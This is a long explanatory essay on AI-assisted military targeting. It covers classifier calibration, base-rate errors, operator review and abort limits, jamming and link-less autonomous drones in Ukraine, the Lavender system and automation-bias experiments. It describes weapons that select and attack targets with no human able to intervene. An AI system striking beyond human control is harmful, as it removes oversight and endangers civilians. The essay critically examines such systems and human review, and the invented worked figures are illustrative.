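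A typical classifier first produces a raw number for each category. A formula called softmax then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive scores that add up to one. Suppose there are two categories, and the raw numbers are 3 for "terrorist gathering" and 0 for "wedding". Since e³ is about 20.1 and e⁰ is 1, the score for "terrorist gathering" is 20.1 / 21.1, or 95 per cent. If training had produced raw numbers twice as large, 6 and 0, the same image would score 99.8 per cent. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) notes that classifier scores like these obey the rules of probability but need not match how often the classifier is right. In the paper's image example, the scores were too close to 0 and 1.

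Some detectors search for whatever the user types in, and their scores can change with the wording. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), which tested such detectors on farm imagery, notes that the same object may score 0.78 under one phrase and 0.15 under another.

Scores are more useful when the software is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a detector whose predictions with a score of 0.8 are right about 80 per cent of the time. Engineers calibrate the software by comparing its scores with known answers and correcting for the difference. The usual methods need labelled examples from the place where the software will be used, and *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that these are often missing in a new setting.

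A person can label pictures of trucks correctly by looking at them, but to label a "terrorist gathering" correctly, someone has to find out who the people were. Governments and investigators never agreed on that after the strikes at Radda and Bounti.

Some detectors stay calibrated when conditions change. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) found that one widely used family, YOLO, had a calibration error of no more than 0.03 in both clear and bad weather, while other types drifted further. But fog only changes what a truck looks like. In a new valley, the share of gatherings that are hostile can also differ, and then the score may be badly off even if everything looks as it did in training.

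Suppose engineers calibrated the software on a collection in which half the gatherings were hostile. Among those that scored 95 per cent, 19 were hostile for every civilian one. The drone is then moved to a valley where one gathering in a hundred is hostile, so the odds of hostility before anyone looks at the image are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. The same image still multiplies the odds by 19, making them 19 to 99. The screen still shows 95 per cent, but the chance that the gathering is hostile is now 16 per cent.

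### Customs missing from the training data

Training shows software what a category of target looks like but never the actual target, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) points out in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. If the training examples don't include a local custom, the software has no way to allow for it.

Suppose 80 per cent of the hostile gatherings in the training data include rifles and 4 per cent of the civilian ones do. Rifles are then twenty times as common at hostile gatherings, so the software will give them a lot of weight. But if 60 per cent of the weddings in this valley include rifles, the real ratio is 80 to 60, and a rifle is hardly evidence that a gathering is hostile.

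Software also doesn't necessarily give an unfamiliar scene a low score. If its categories don't include "wedding", softmax still has to divide the whole 100 per cent among the ones it has. Shaya found something similar with vehicles. When the network had images of most types from the current radar angle but lacked them for a few, it recognised those few 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent when it lacked that angle for every type (both at a gap of 45 degrees). It assigned most of them to the types it did have from that angle. Gatherings aren't vehicles, but software with a lot of footage of armed meetings in the valley, and none of its weddings, might go wrong in the same way.

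More direct evidence on customs comes from vision-language models, which take in a picture and answer in words. *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures* (Yu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of them on 77 photographs of fires. Nearly all the models identified Burning Man, the American desert festival, at least 80 per cent of the time. All scored zero on Huobajie, the torch festival of the Yi people in China, although the paper also prints one answer in which GPT-4o identifies it correctly. Some models mistook wildfires or burning buildings for festivals. The prompt asked them to name a cultural event, which pushed them towards celebrations. I expect an instruction to look for threats would push them the other way.

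 The sample was small and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones probably know more festivals.

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CultureVLM*, tested 16 models on material from 188 countries and regions and found them weaker on African and Asian concepts than on Western ones. Further training on that material improved them. An armed force could collect footage of local weddings and train its model on it, provided someone realises that such footage is missing from the training data.

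### A thousand gatherings

The numbers in this example are invented. Over some months a drone observes 1,000 gatherings in the valley, of which 10 are hostile and 990 are civilian. The base rate, the share of gatherings that are hostile, is 1 per cent. The software correctly labels 95 per cent of the hostile gatherings and mislabels 5 per cent of the civilian ones as hostile.

- Hostile gatherings labelled hostile: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
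- Civilian gatherings labelled hostile: 990 × 0.05 = 49.5
- Chance that a gathering labelled hostile really is: 9.5 / (9.5 + 49.5) = 9.5 / 59 ≈ 16 per cent

So about five out of six "terrorist gatherings" are civilian, although the software is right 95 per cent of the time for both civilian and hostile gatherings. Civilian gatherings are so much more common that the 5 per cent it mislabels outnumber the hostile ones it correctly flags. If 200 of the 1,000 were hostile, the software would correctly flag 190 and wrongly flag 800 × 0.05 = 40, and the chance that a flagged gathering was hostile would be 190 / 230 ≈ 83 per cent.

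People often overlook how common a condition is when they interpret a test result. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of breast-cancer screening. If 1 per cent of the women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80 per cent of cancers and clears 90 per cent of healthy women, only about 7 per cent of those who test positive have cancer.

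In this example, the operator recognises 90 per cent of hostile gatherings and mistakes 10 per cent of civilian ones for hostile. The calculation assumes for now that the operator's errors are independent of the software's, so the operator is no more likely to misjudge a wedding that the software mislabels than any other wedding. If 10 in 1,000 gatherings are hostile, the four combinations of software label and operator judgement give the following results.

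| Software's label | Operator's judgment | Hostile gatherings | Civilian gatherings | Chance of hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Hostile | 9.5 × 0.9 = 8.55 | 49.5 × 0.1 = 4.95 | 8.55 / 13.5 ≈ 63% |
| Hostile | Wedding | 9.5 × 0.1 = 0.95 | 49.5 × 0.9 = 44.55 | 0.95 / 45.5 ≈ 2% |
| Civilian | Hostile | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 940.5 × 0.1 = 94.05 | 0.45 / 94.5 ≈ 0.5% |
| Civilian | Wedding | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 940.5 × 0.9 = 846.45 | 0.05 / 846.5 ≈ 0.006% |

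When the software labels a gathering hostile and the operator sees a wedding, the gathering is civilian about 98 times in 100. This is because hostile gatherings are rare, not because the operator is the better judge. In this example the software is better on both counts, and the disagreement raises the chance of hostility from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent.

With 200 hostile gatherings, the operator would miss 19 of the 190 that the software correctly flagged and recognise as harmless 36 of the 40 that it wrongly flagged. The chance of hostility when they disagree in this way changes considerably, to 19 / 55 ≈ 35 per cent. People arguing over whether to trust the operator or the software may therefore be disagreeing about the base rate, which nobody is likely to know precisely. The base rate also depends on why the drone is there. A crew that films whatever it passes over will see mostly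 harmless gatherings, while one that follows good tips will see a larger share of hostile ones.

### When both rely on the same evidence

The most doubtful assumption in the example is that the operator and the software judge independently. They may be using the same video, and whatever makes a wedding look like a meeting of fighters (no women in view, for example) can mislead both.

Suppose the operator still misjudges 10 per cent of civilian gatherings overall, but about half of those the software wrongly flags. The software and the operator then both call 49.5 × 0.5 = 24.75 civilian gatherings hostile, instead of 4.95. If nothing changes for the hostile gatherings, the chance of hostility when both agree falls from 63 per cent to 8.55 / 33.3 ≈ 26 per cent. If the operator merely repeats the label, the chance is 16 per cent, the same as with the label alone. The chance of hostility when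 the operator alone sees a wedding changes less, rising from 2 to about 4 per cent.

Different sources aren't necessarily independent either. In the firefight that Ramos recalls, intercepts, snipers and machine-gunners all pointed to the same wrong conclusion. A bad tip can easily produce this kind of false agreement. If an informant has reported that a commander will be at the compound, the crew arrives expecting a commander, and the software may have the same report among its inputs. In that case, an operator who treats the label as confirming the tip counts the tip twice.

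Outdated records are another common source of error. In February 2026 the United States bombed a school in Iran and killed nearly 200 people, according to Inside Story, which mentions reports that the intelligence databases may have been out of date. Khlaaf says it is still unclear whether AI played any part. But if a database still lists a building as military years after it stopped being one, software and an officer who both rely on that database will agree on the same wrong label.

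### What each may know that the other doesn't

A disagreement is easier to interpret when the two sides have different information. Much of what an operator can contribute never enters the software, and the software may use records the operator has never opened.

| Information | Who is likelier to have it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Local customs, such as rifles at weddings | Operator | A custom from one province may not hold in the next |
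| The season, for instance the weeks when families usually marry | Operator | Fighters can meet in the wedding season too |
| A call from someone on the ground | Operator | The caller may be mistaken or lying |
| Weeks of tracking of vehicles and phones | Software | Someone may have sold the car or lent the phone |
| Intercepted calls and messages | Software | A translation may be wrong |

An operator on another continent may know nothing about local weddings, and engineers could give the software a calendar, so neither side necessarily has the better local knowledge. The strength of each side's judgment depends on whether it has already taken account of the other's evidence. If the label is based on rifles and trucks, an operator who knows that wedding guests here bring rifles in trucks has good reason to doubt it. If it is based on an intercepted call in which a wanted man says he is on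 his way to the compound, the wedding cloth on a car bonnet doesn't rebut it, because he may be on his way to the wedding.

### What the screen would have to show

The operator can make that distinction only if the interface helps. According to CSIS, Maven draws a yellow box around a potential target in live video, and the user can select it, compare the available weapons and order a strike from the same screen. CSIS adds that people remain responsible for reviewing the labels and that the software makes this quick. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson describes a map with white dots that each give a location's coordinates and elevation, what is there, and whether it is friendly or hostile.

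A label and a confidence score may be enough for a tank in a field, but for the courtyard, the operator would need to see what the software recognised separately from what it inferred. Instead of "terrorist gathering, 95 per cent", the screen might show fourteen vehicles, about forty adults and twelve probable rifles, and, separately, a phone that a suspect used nineteen days ago. Each item would need a date and a source, so that the operator could notice if three reports all came from one informant. It would also help to know whether the software could have chosen "wedding" as a label, and whether its training data included any weddings from the region.

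The operator would also need to know how many gatherings with this label, in places like this one, turned out to be hostile when someone investigated. Where nobody has investigated, the entry should be "unknown".

Explanations of individual labels can supply some of this. A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affected the result, which can show that a network is relying on the wrong thing. Shaya cites earlier researchers who used such maps on a network with 97.6 per cent accuracy and found that it relied on the background for six of the ten vehicle types. A map of the courtyard might show that the label depends more on the compound's walls than on the people inside them, which would be a strong reason to distrust the label.

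If the map highlights the rifles, the operator learns less, because the software could have found real rifles and given them weight at either a wedding or a meeting of fighters. The map can't show how common rifles are at local weddings or whether the informant was lying.

Written explanations can be more informative, but they can also make a bad answer sound reasonable. One model that Yu and colleagues tested labelled a wildfire as Guy Fawkes Night, the British bonfire festival. Its explanation was that the large fire resembled the traditional bonfires and that the event appeared to be a public gathering. This at least shows the reader that the model had little evidence besides the fire. An operator who reads "armed men, several vehicles, isolated compound" under the label can likewise ask whether a wedding would have produced the same list.

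## Whether the operator can still stop the strike

An operator who must approve each strike can prevent one by refusing. To stop a strike already under way, the operator needs a working link to the weapon, a control that can stop it, the authority to use that control, and enough time to do so.

### Link, time, control and authority

A drone's radio link carries video down to the crew and commands up to the aircraft, and the two can fail separately. A jammer drowns out the signal at a receiver. The command receiver is on the drone, within the enemy's reach, while the video receiver may be far from the fighting. An operator can therefore still see the courtyard clearly after losing the ability to send commands.

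People need time just to understand what they are looking at. When a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot's operator had less than ten seconds, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI argues that in so short a time it makes little difference whether the system is in manual or automatic mode.

A second Patriot accident in the same war shows how a control can fail. After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, the Army had crews keep their launchers on standby so that firing would take a deliberate extra step. An officer then ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, and the system fired automatically. According to the account ARI cites, the officer either did not know the command would make the system fire or forgot under pressure.

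Authority was the missing condition in Uruzgan in 2010, where the analysts in Florida reported children but could not order anyone to stop. An operator who has an abort button but needs a commander's permission to press it also lacks authority.

How much each gap matters depends on what happens when the operator does nothing.

| What goes wrong | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
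|---|---|---|---|
| The link fails | No approval arrives, so the drone holds fire | The drone strikes or holds fire, depending on its programming | Nothing changes, since the drone needs no link |
| Time runs out | The drone holds fire | The strike goes ahead | The strike goes ahead |
| The operator misunderstands the control | The operator may approve a strike by accident | The operator may think the strike is off when it isn't | There is no control to misunderstand after launch |
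| The operator lacks authority | Someone else may approve the strike | The strike goes ahead unless someone with authority stops it | Authority ends at launch |

The protection in the first column lasts only until the operator approves the strike. If a child runs across the courtyard a moment later, the operator has to get a stop command through in time, just as a human on the loop would.

### After release

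Many drone-launched missiles, including most versions of the Hellfire, home in on a laser spot that the crew keeps on the target. If the crew moves the spot to empty ground, the missile turns to follow it. This works only while the missile has enough flight time left to turn.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly the operator loses the chance to divert the missile. Suppose the missile can accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity. Suppose also that the laser moves three seconds after the child appears, because the operator has to react and a satellite link adds a delay. If t is the number of seconds then left before impact, the missile can shift its point of impact by ½ × 20 × t² metres.

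- Child appears 10 seconds before impact: t = 7, a shift of 490 metres
- Child appears 6 seconds before impact: t = 3, a shift of 90 metres
- Child appears 4 seconds before impact: t = 1, a shift of 10 metres

If the crew tried to divert the missile with four seconds left, it would probably still hit the courtyard, and with less than three seconds left it would hit before the laser moved. The crew also needs somewhere safe to send the missile, which may be hard to find near a wedding. At Bounti, for example, the women and small children were cooking about a kilometre from the men.

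In the 2021 Kabul strike, the CIA's warning came seconds before impact, very likely too late to divert the missile. But a child had appeared in the video two minutes before launch, when the operator could still have stopped the strike by not firing.

Other weapons give the operator even less control after release. A bomb that steers by satellite to fixed coordinates usually accepts no new instructions, and neither does a missile that homes in with its own radar. An operator can sometimes call off a loitering munition, a small drone that circles with a warhead and then dives into its target. The makers of the American Switchblade and the Israeli Harop both advertise that an operator can break off an attack and the weapon will climb away and resume circling. But the operator needs a link to do this, and late in a steep dive the munition can no longer pull up.

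If the link fails before the operator aborts the strike, the weapon does what its designers or crew chose in advance, which may be to fly home, crash somewhere harmless or continue the attack. That choice could matter more to the wedding guests' safety than the operator's abort button.

### Why jamming favours drones without a link

In Ukraine both armies jam each other's radio links, and a drone that depends on its pilot can become useless just before it reaches the target. Kramer (2026) reports in the *New York Times* article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that the pilots have also become prime targets.

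One remedy is to have a person choose the target. The pilot picks a vehicle on the screen, the software locks on, and the drone flies the last stretch by itself. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that such software once recognised targets from about 300 metres and now averages 1 kilometre in combat, or up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. It also reports that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed.

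The longer range also lengthens the time in which the pilot may be unable to call off the strike. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds, 1 kilometre in 36 seconds and 2 kilometres in 72 seconds. If the link is gone by the time the drone is 2 kilometres away, the pilot who chose the target can't cancel the strike for more than a minute before impact. Somebody could easily walk up to the vehicle in that time.

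A drone can also be built without a link to an operator. Russia's V2U drone reportedly selects its own targets. Ukrainian technicians who examined captured V2Us found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software but no parts that would let an operator control the drone, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

An army can keep the pilot in control despite jamming. Both sides also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, so the pilot can watch and steer until impact. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so it doesn't suit every mission. An army that gives up the link has therefore usually weighed the pilot's control against range, cost and the safety of its pilots.

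### A gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. One of them, which looked like a model aeroplane, hit a wall on its way in and exploded. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was running away, and two men aged 41 and 48. In a report published that August, Kramer was the first to say that the drone had been flying without a pilot.

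Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence, which comes mainly from Ukrainian officials and experts who examined the wreckage of this drone and others. The drones had cameras but no antennas. About six flew in a group, and none sent out radio signals. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. Nvidia doesn't sell these in Russia, but resellers do, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026).

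The computer was unencrypted, so the investigators could open it. They reported finding pictures of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera view to stay on course, and code that showed what it had been trained to attack, including propane tanks. They concluded that people had chosen the gas station and that the software was meant to pick the exact target once the drone got close.

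Outsiders can check only part of this. *New York Times* reporters photographed the computers in two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed the model. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, but the module alone isn't enough to tell what software it was running.

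The missing antenna matters more than the computer to whether an operator can intervene. A drone without an antenna can't receive an order to stop, whether its software selects a target or follows a programmed route. The terrain pictures also suggest that the drone had no pilot, since a piloted drone would have little use for them.

This failure also differed from labelling a wedding hostile. Nobody has suggested that the software mistook Bubynets for a soldier. If the Ukrainian account is right, the drone was searching for a tank, flew into a wall, and did not factor in the people nearby. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says its operators had "selected a target category, not a victim". A pilot watching the video could have turned the drone away from the people on the ground, but might not have chosen to, since Ukrainian air-defence officials say Russia had been targeting gas stations deliberately.

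### Ten drones near Bakhmut

The other case is older but became public only in June 2026, when *New Scientist* published the account of Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. He said Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, the drones flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which the software searched for targets by itself.

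Nobody could watch or interrupt the strike. "There is no connection to the drone at all," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Drones with human pilots later flew over and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

All of this comes from one named source, Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones for a living. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, because Ukraine officially prohibits AI from making the final decision to attack. Kokhanovskyy's account is plausible because the technology existed by then, but it is weaker evidence than the Zaporizhzhia wreckage. The test may not have been the first such attack either. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made drones able to attack without a data link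 had hunted retreating fighters in Libya, though the panel did not confirm that the drones had killed anyone.

The people who launched the ten drones still chose the area, the moment and presumably what the software would look for. After that they had no way to learn that anything had changed, and ten minutes is long enough for a family to drive into a field. The risk may have been small near a front line that most civilians had fled, but it would be much larger in the valley with the wedding.

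The later inspection flight found bodies and a truck but couldn't show what the ten drones had detected or why they attacked. A drone without a link leaves no video or operator's log, as Small Wars Journal notes, so a mistaken attack may never be discovered.

Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said Ukrainian forces were still testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Ukrainian officials were also discussing with defence companies whether to relax the prohibition, according to Tom's Hardware.

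### Lavender and the twenty-second approval

An operator can have a link to the weapon, a control for stopping the strike and full authority to use it, but so little time that their approval means almost nothing. The best-known example is Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza that marked individual people as suspected members of armed groups. The journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of it in April 2024 in the sister publications *+972* and *Local Call*. Fortune (2024) reported that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people at one point.

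Abraham's sources, unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking the reasons or the raw intelligence. One said he had served as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, making sure it was a man, before authorising a bombing (quoted in Longreads, 2024). The officers knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

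If that rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 did not belong on it. Checking that the target was male could catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but not a policeman or a cousin with the same name. The same check would not have helped at Bounti, where everyone under surveillance was male.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute this account. In its reply to the *Guardian*, the IDF said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. In a later statement, the IDF added that such tools can't be the sole basis for identifying a target, and that an operational commander decides whether to strike, not the intelligence officer who identified the target.

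Some of the army's account is compatible with what the officers said. An army can require an independent examination of each target while the people under pressure to produce targets spend only 20 seconds on it. But the two accounts contradict each other on what Lavender did. The officers said it marked people as probable members of an armed group, which is more than the database the army described.

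Outside observers could not settle the matter. Fortune noted that it could not verify the unnamed sources. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares the two accounts and cites two scholars, Mimran and Dahan, who describe the tools as only a preliminary step in targeting. Their description supports the army's account of the procedure but gives little indication of how long anyone spent on it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says nobody can fully judge the claims unless the army opens its systems, but concludes that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy. The 20-second figure is therefore a serious allegation by someone who says he did the job, and it may not describe every unit or the later months of the war.

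### What careful review would cost

The time needed for review explains the temptation. The table shows how long it would take to review 37,000 names once each, both in total and for a team of fifty analysts working eight hours a day.

| Time per name | Total hours | Fifty analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | about half a working day |
| 20 minutes | 12,333 | about 31 working days |
| 90 minutes | 55,500 | about 139 working days |

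The calculation is only an illustration, since the list kept changing and the army did not attack everyone on it. The Conversation cites an Israeli intelligence officer who reportedly said that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". At 20 minutes per target, however, fifty people could have reviewed them all in about a month. That is a lot of skilled work in wartime, but an army that declines to do it is choosing how many people to assign to review and how quickly to strike.

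Much of the work also isn't urgent. Whether a man belongs to an armed group seldom changes within hours, so analysts can assess this well before anyone plans a strike. But where he is and who is with him can change within a minute, so somebody has to check just before the strike whether he is, for example, at a wedding.

The same problem has come up in the 2026 war with Iran, where American forces used the Maven Smart System, which has Anthropic's Claude model built into it. Citing press reports, ARI says the system let them strike at a pace that people could not have sustained without it. ARI adds that the campaign produced documented targeting errors, and that nobody knows whether analysts can assess the software's recommendations at that speed. A group of US senators wrote to the Pentagon in March 2026 to ask about civilian casualties. None of this shows that Maven caused a particular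 error, and there is less public evidence about how people reviewed its output than there is for Lavender.

In an interview for *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026), Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross said that armies now produce targets faster and also attack them faster. He worries that this combination leaves less room for human control at either stage.

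ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence and a waiver for commanders. It cites research, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, to argue that people understand almost nothing of a new situation in under three seconds and gain little after about seven. That may be true of traffic, but it is hard to believe of a gathering like the one at Bounti, where the useful clues took hours to build up. The reported 20-second approvals would also have satisfied the five-second rule. ARI presents the rule as a minimum and says that operators also need training and a screen that shows the basis for each recommendation.

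### Whether a gathering calls for speed

The military case for speed is strongest against an incoming missile. A ship's crew that stops to deliberate may die, which is why navies have had automatic defences for decades. ARI extends the argument to command in general, reasoning that the side that observes, decides and acts sooner has an advantage. It considers lost communications the best reason for autonomy, because a drone that needs a pilot is useless without a link. Kramer reports that some experts argue weapons with AI may be safer than ordinary shells and unguided bombs, which cannot detect what is below them.

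A gathering in a valley seldom fits these conditions. The men at Bounti sat in the same place for six hours before the bombs fell, and the Army found no urgent need for the Uruzgan attack. The crew of a drone that can circle for hours and send back video usually has a working link, so the argument from jamming doesn't apply to them either. Much of the time that software saves is in finding the gathering. An armed force can use it for that and still let a person take half an hour to decide whether to strike. Similarly, ARI quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre as saying that in many applications a human could authorise each target without much delay.

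There are exceptions, such as when soldiers nearby may be about to come under fire, or when the gathering is breaking up and a commander the force has hunted for years is getting into a car. A drone that spends six hours over one courtyard also can't watch anything else, and it may be shot down if the enemy has air defences. Fighters who leave may kill people the next day. More time doesn't guarantee a better answer either, as the eight hours over Kabul showed. Someone can state each of these reasons to hurry, and a commander can check whether it applies in a particular case, but none of them justifies a fixed limit of a few seconds for every gathering.

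In the invented valley with 1,000 gatherings, 10 of them hostile, an operator who used the link to veto every strike on what looked like a wedding would spare about 45 of the 50 civilian gatherings that the software labelled hostile, and would let one hostile gathering go. If the operator was misled by the same things as the software and recognised only half of the wrongly labelled weddings, the veto would still spare about 25.

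If 200 of the 1,000 gatherings are hostile, the choice is harder, because the veto would spare 36 civilian gatherings but let 19 hostile ones go. A commander who had lost soldiers to roadside bombs might not accept that. All these figures assume that the operator uses the veto whenever the gathering looks like a wedding, regardless of the label.

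## Whether operators hold to their own judgment

An operator's veto protects the wedding guests only if the operator still believes they are at a wedding after the drone labels them a terrorist gathering. Psychologists distinguish two ways people misuse a machine's advice.

Automation bias means following a machine's advice when it is wrong and one's own evidence contradicts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from a Georgetown University research centre, describes two forms. An error of commission is following a wrong recommendation, such as approving the strike on the wedding. An error of omission is doing nothing because the machine raised no alarm. For example, a crew might stop looking for children because the software has marked none. The targeting experiments provide very little evidence about errors of omission.

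Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, or trusting it less than equally good human advice. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier examples. In one, people who saw an algorithm make a forecasting mistake lost more trust in it than others lost in a human who made the same mistake. In the other, people searching photographs for a camouflaged soldier preferred their own answers to those of an aid that was more accurate than they were.

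### A robot that answered at random

The most alarming results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants flew a simulated drone to twelve places. At each one, they saw eight grey aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, with a tick on those that held enemies and a tilde on those that held civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its mark and had to say which mark it had carried. A robot gave its own answer, and the participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile.

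The robot contradicted the participant half the time, regardless of who was right. It had introduced itself as fallible and said that the final decision was the participant's. The researchers had shown everyone pictures of children and of the damage a drone strike does. They had also said that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not avoid causing deaths by never firing.

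| | Students, in the laboratory | US adults, online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed their choice about killing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The online group ended up doing worse than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed their judgments 67.9 per cent of the time with an animated humanoid and 65.1 per cent with a plain machine that displayed its answers as text, the version most like a label on an operator's screen.

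Changing one's answer can be sensible. Suppose a participant is right 70 per cent of the time and believes that the robot is right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it's the participant is 0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 37 per cent, so it would make sense to defer to the robot. The online participants did think the robot was better at the task, rating it 3.78 out of 5 and themselves 2.85. Their mistake was therefore largely their belief about the robot, and they had little chance to discover it because nobody told them which answers had been right. Operators also have little chance to discover such a mistake if nobody investigates the strikes.

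Participants who kept their answer had also started out more confident in it, at about 66 per cent, than those who changed theirs, at about 50 per cent. Even those who kept their answer ended up eight or nine points less confident.

In both groups, people gave up the answer "civilian" less readily than the answer "enemy", which Holbrook and colleagues attribute to a reluctance to kill. This is mildly encouraging for the wedding case, where the operator believes the guests are civilians.

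They also warn that the task doesn't resemble real target identification. The task tested memory, and the mark had disappeared by the time the robot spoke. A drone operator who doubts what they saw can usually look at the courtyard again.

### Cadets at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested people on a task where they could check the advice themselves. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They did five practice rounds, then ten timed rounds with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. In some rounds they got no advice. In the others, after the cadet answered, an algorithm or a human analyst gave an answer that might be right or wrong, and the cadet could change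 theirs.

The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. They came from an earlier study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024.

In the main result, cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Both figures are misleadingly low. They cover only the five easier rounds, in which a careful person could work out the right answer. The total number of trials also seems to include every trial with algorithmic advice, even though the advice was right in about half of them and there was no wrong advice to follow. The 236 cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved algorithmic advice, which gives about 524 trials, close to the 516 that Kahn and colleagues report.

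Dividing by the other half gives about 8 per cent for the cadets (20 of 258) and 18 per cent for the civilians (143 of 796). The paper's own estimates for wrong-advice trials alone are almost the same, at 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

People probably gave in at an even higher rate when the advice contradicted them. Because there were only two possible answers, wrong advice contradicted only those whose first answer was right. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the civilians 52 per cent. If they did as well in the easier test rounds, about a tenth of the contradicted cadets and about a third of the contradicted civilians gave in. This estimate is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

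The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. The paper reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and concludes that aversion is much more common than automation bias. But only about 258 of the cadets' trials contained correct advice, and the paper counts 229 rejections, which would mean cadets rejected correct advice about 89 per cent of the time. The count more likely includes trials in which the advice agreed with a cadet's correct first answer, so the cadet had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. The 44 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how often people reject good advice.

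The gap between cadets and civilians looks more solid, but its cause is uncertain. The researchers suggest military education and experience with AI, but say they can't prove it, and nobody compared trained cadets with untrained ones. The gap remains in estimates that allow for the civilians' practice score of 52 per cent, which is close to guessing and would give them little reason to hold on to their answers. But the civilians also answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and came from nine countries instead of one.

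The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when they were told it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made no significant difference. The paper treats this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But in the experiment, the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. The cadets were responding to an assurance they couldn't check, and a contractor's sales claims could affect operators in the same way.

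### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler studied people much closer to the real job. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, they rebuilt the interface of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

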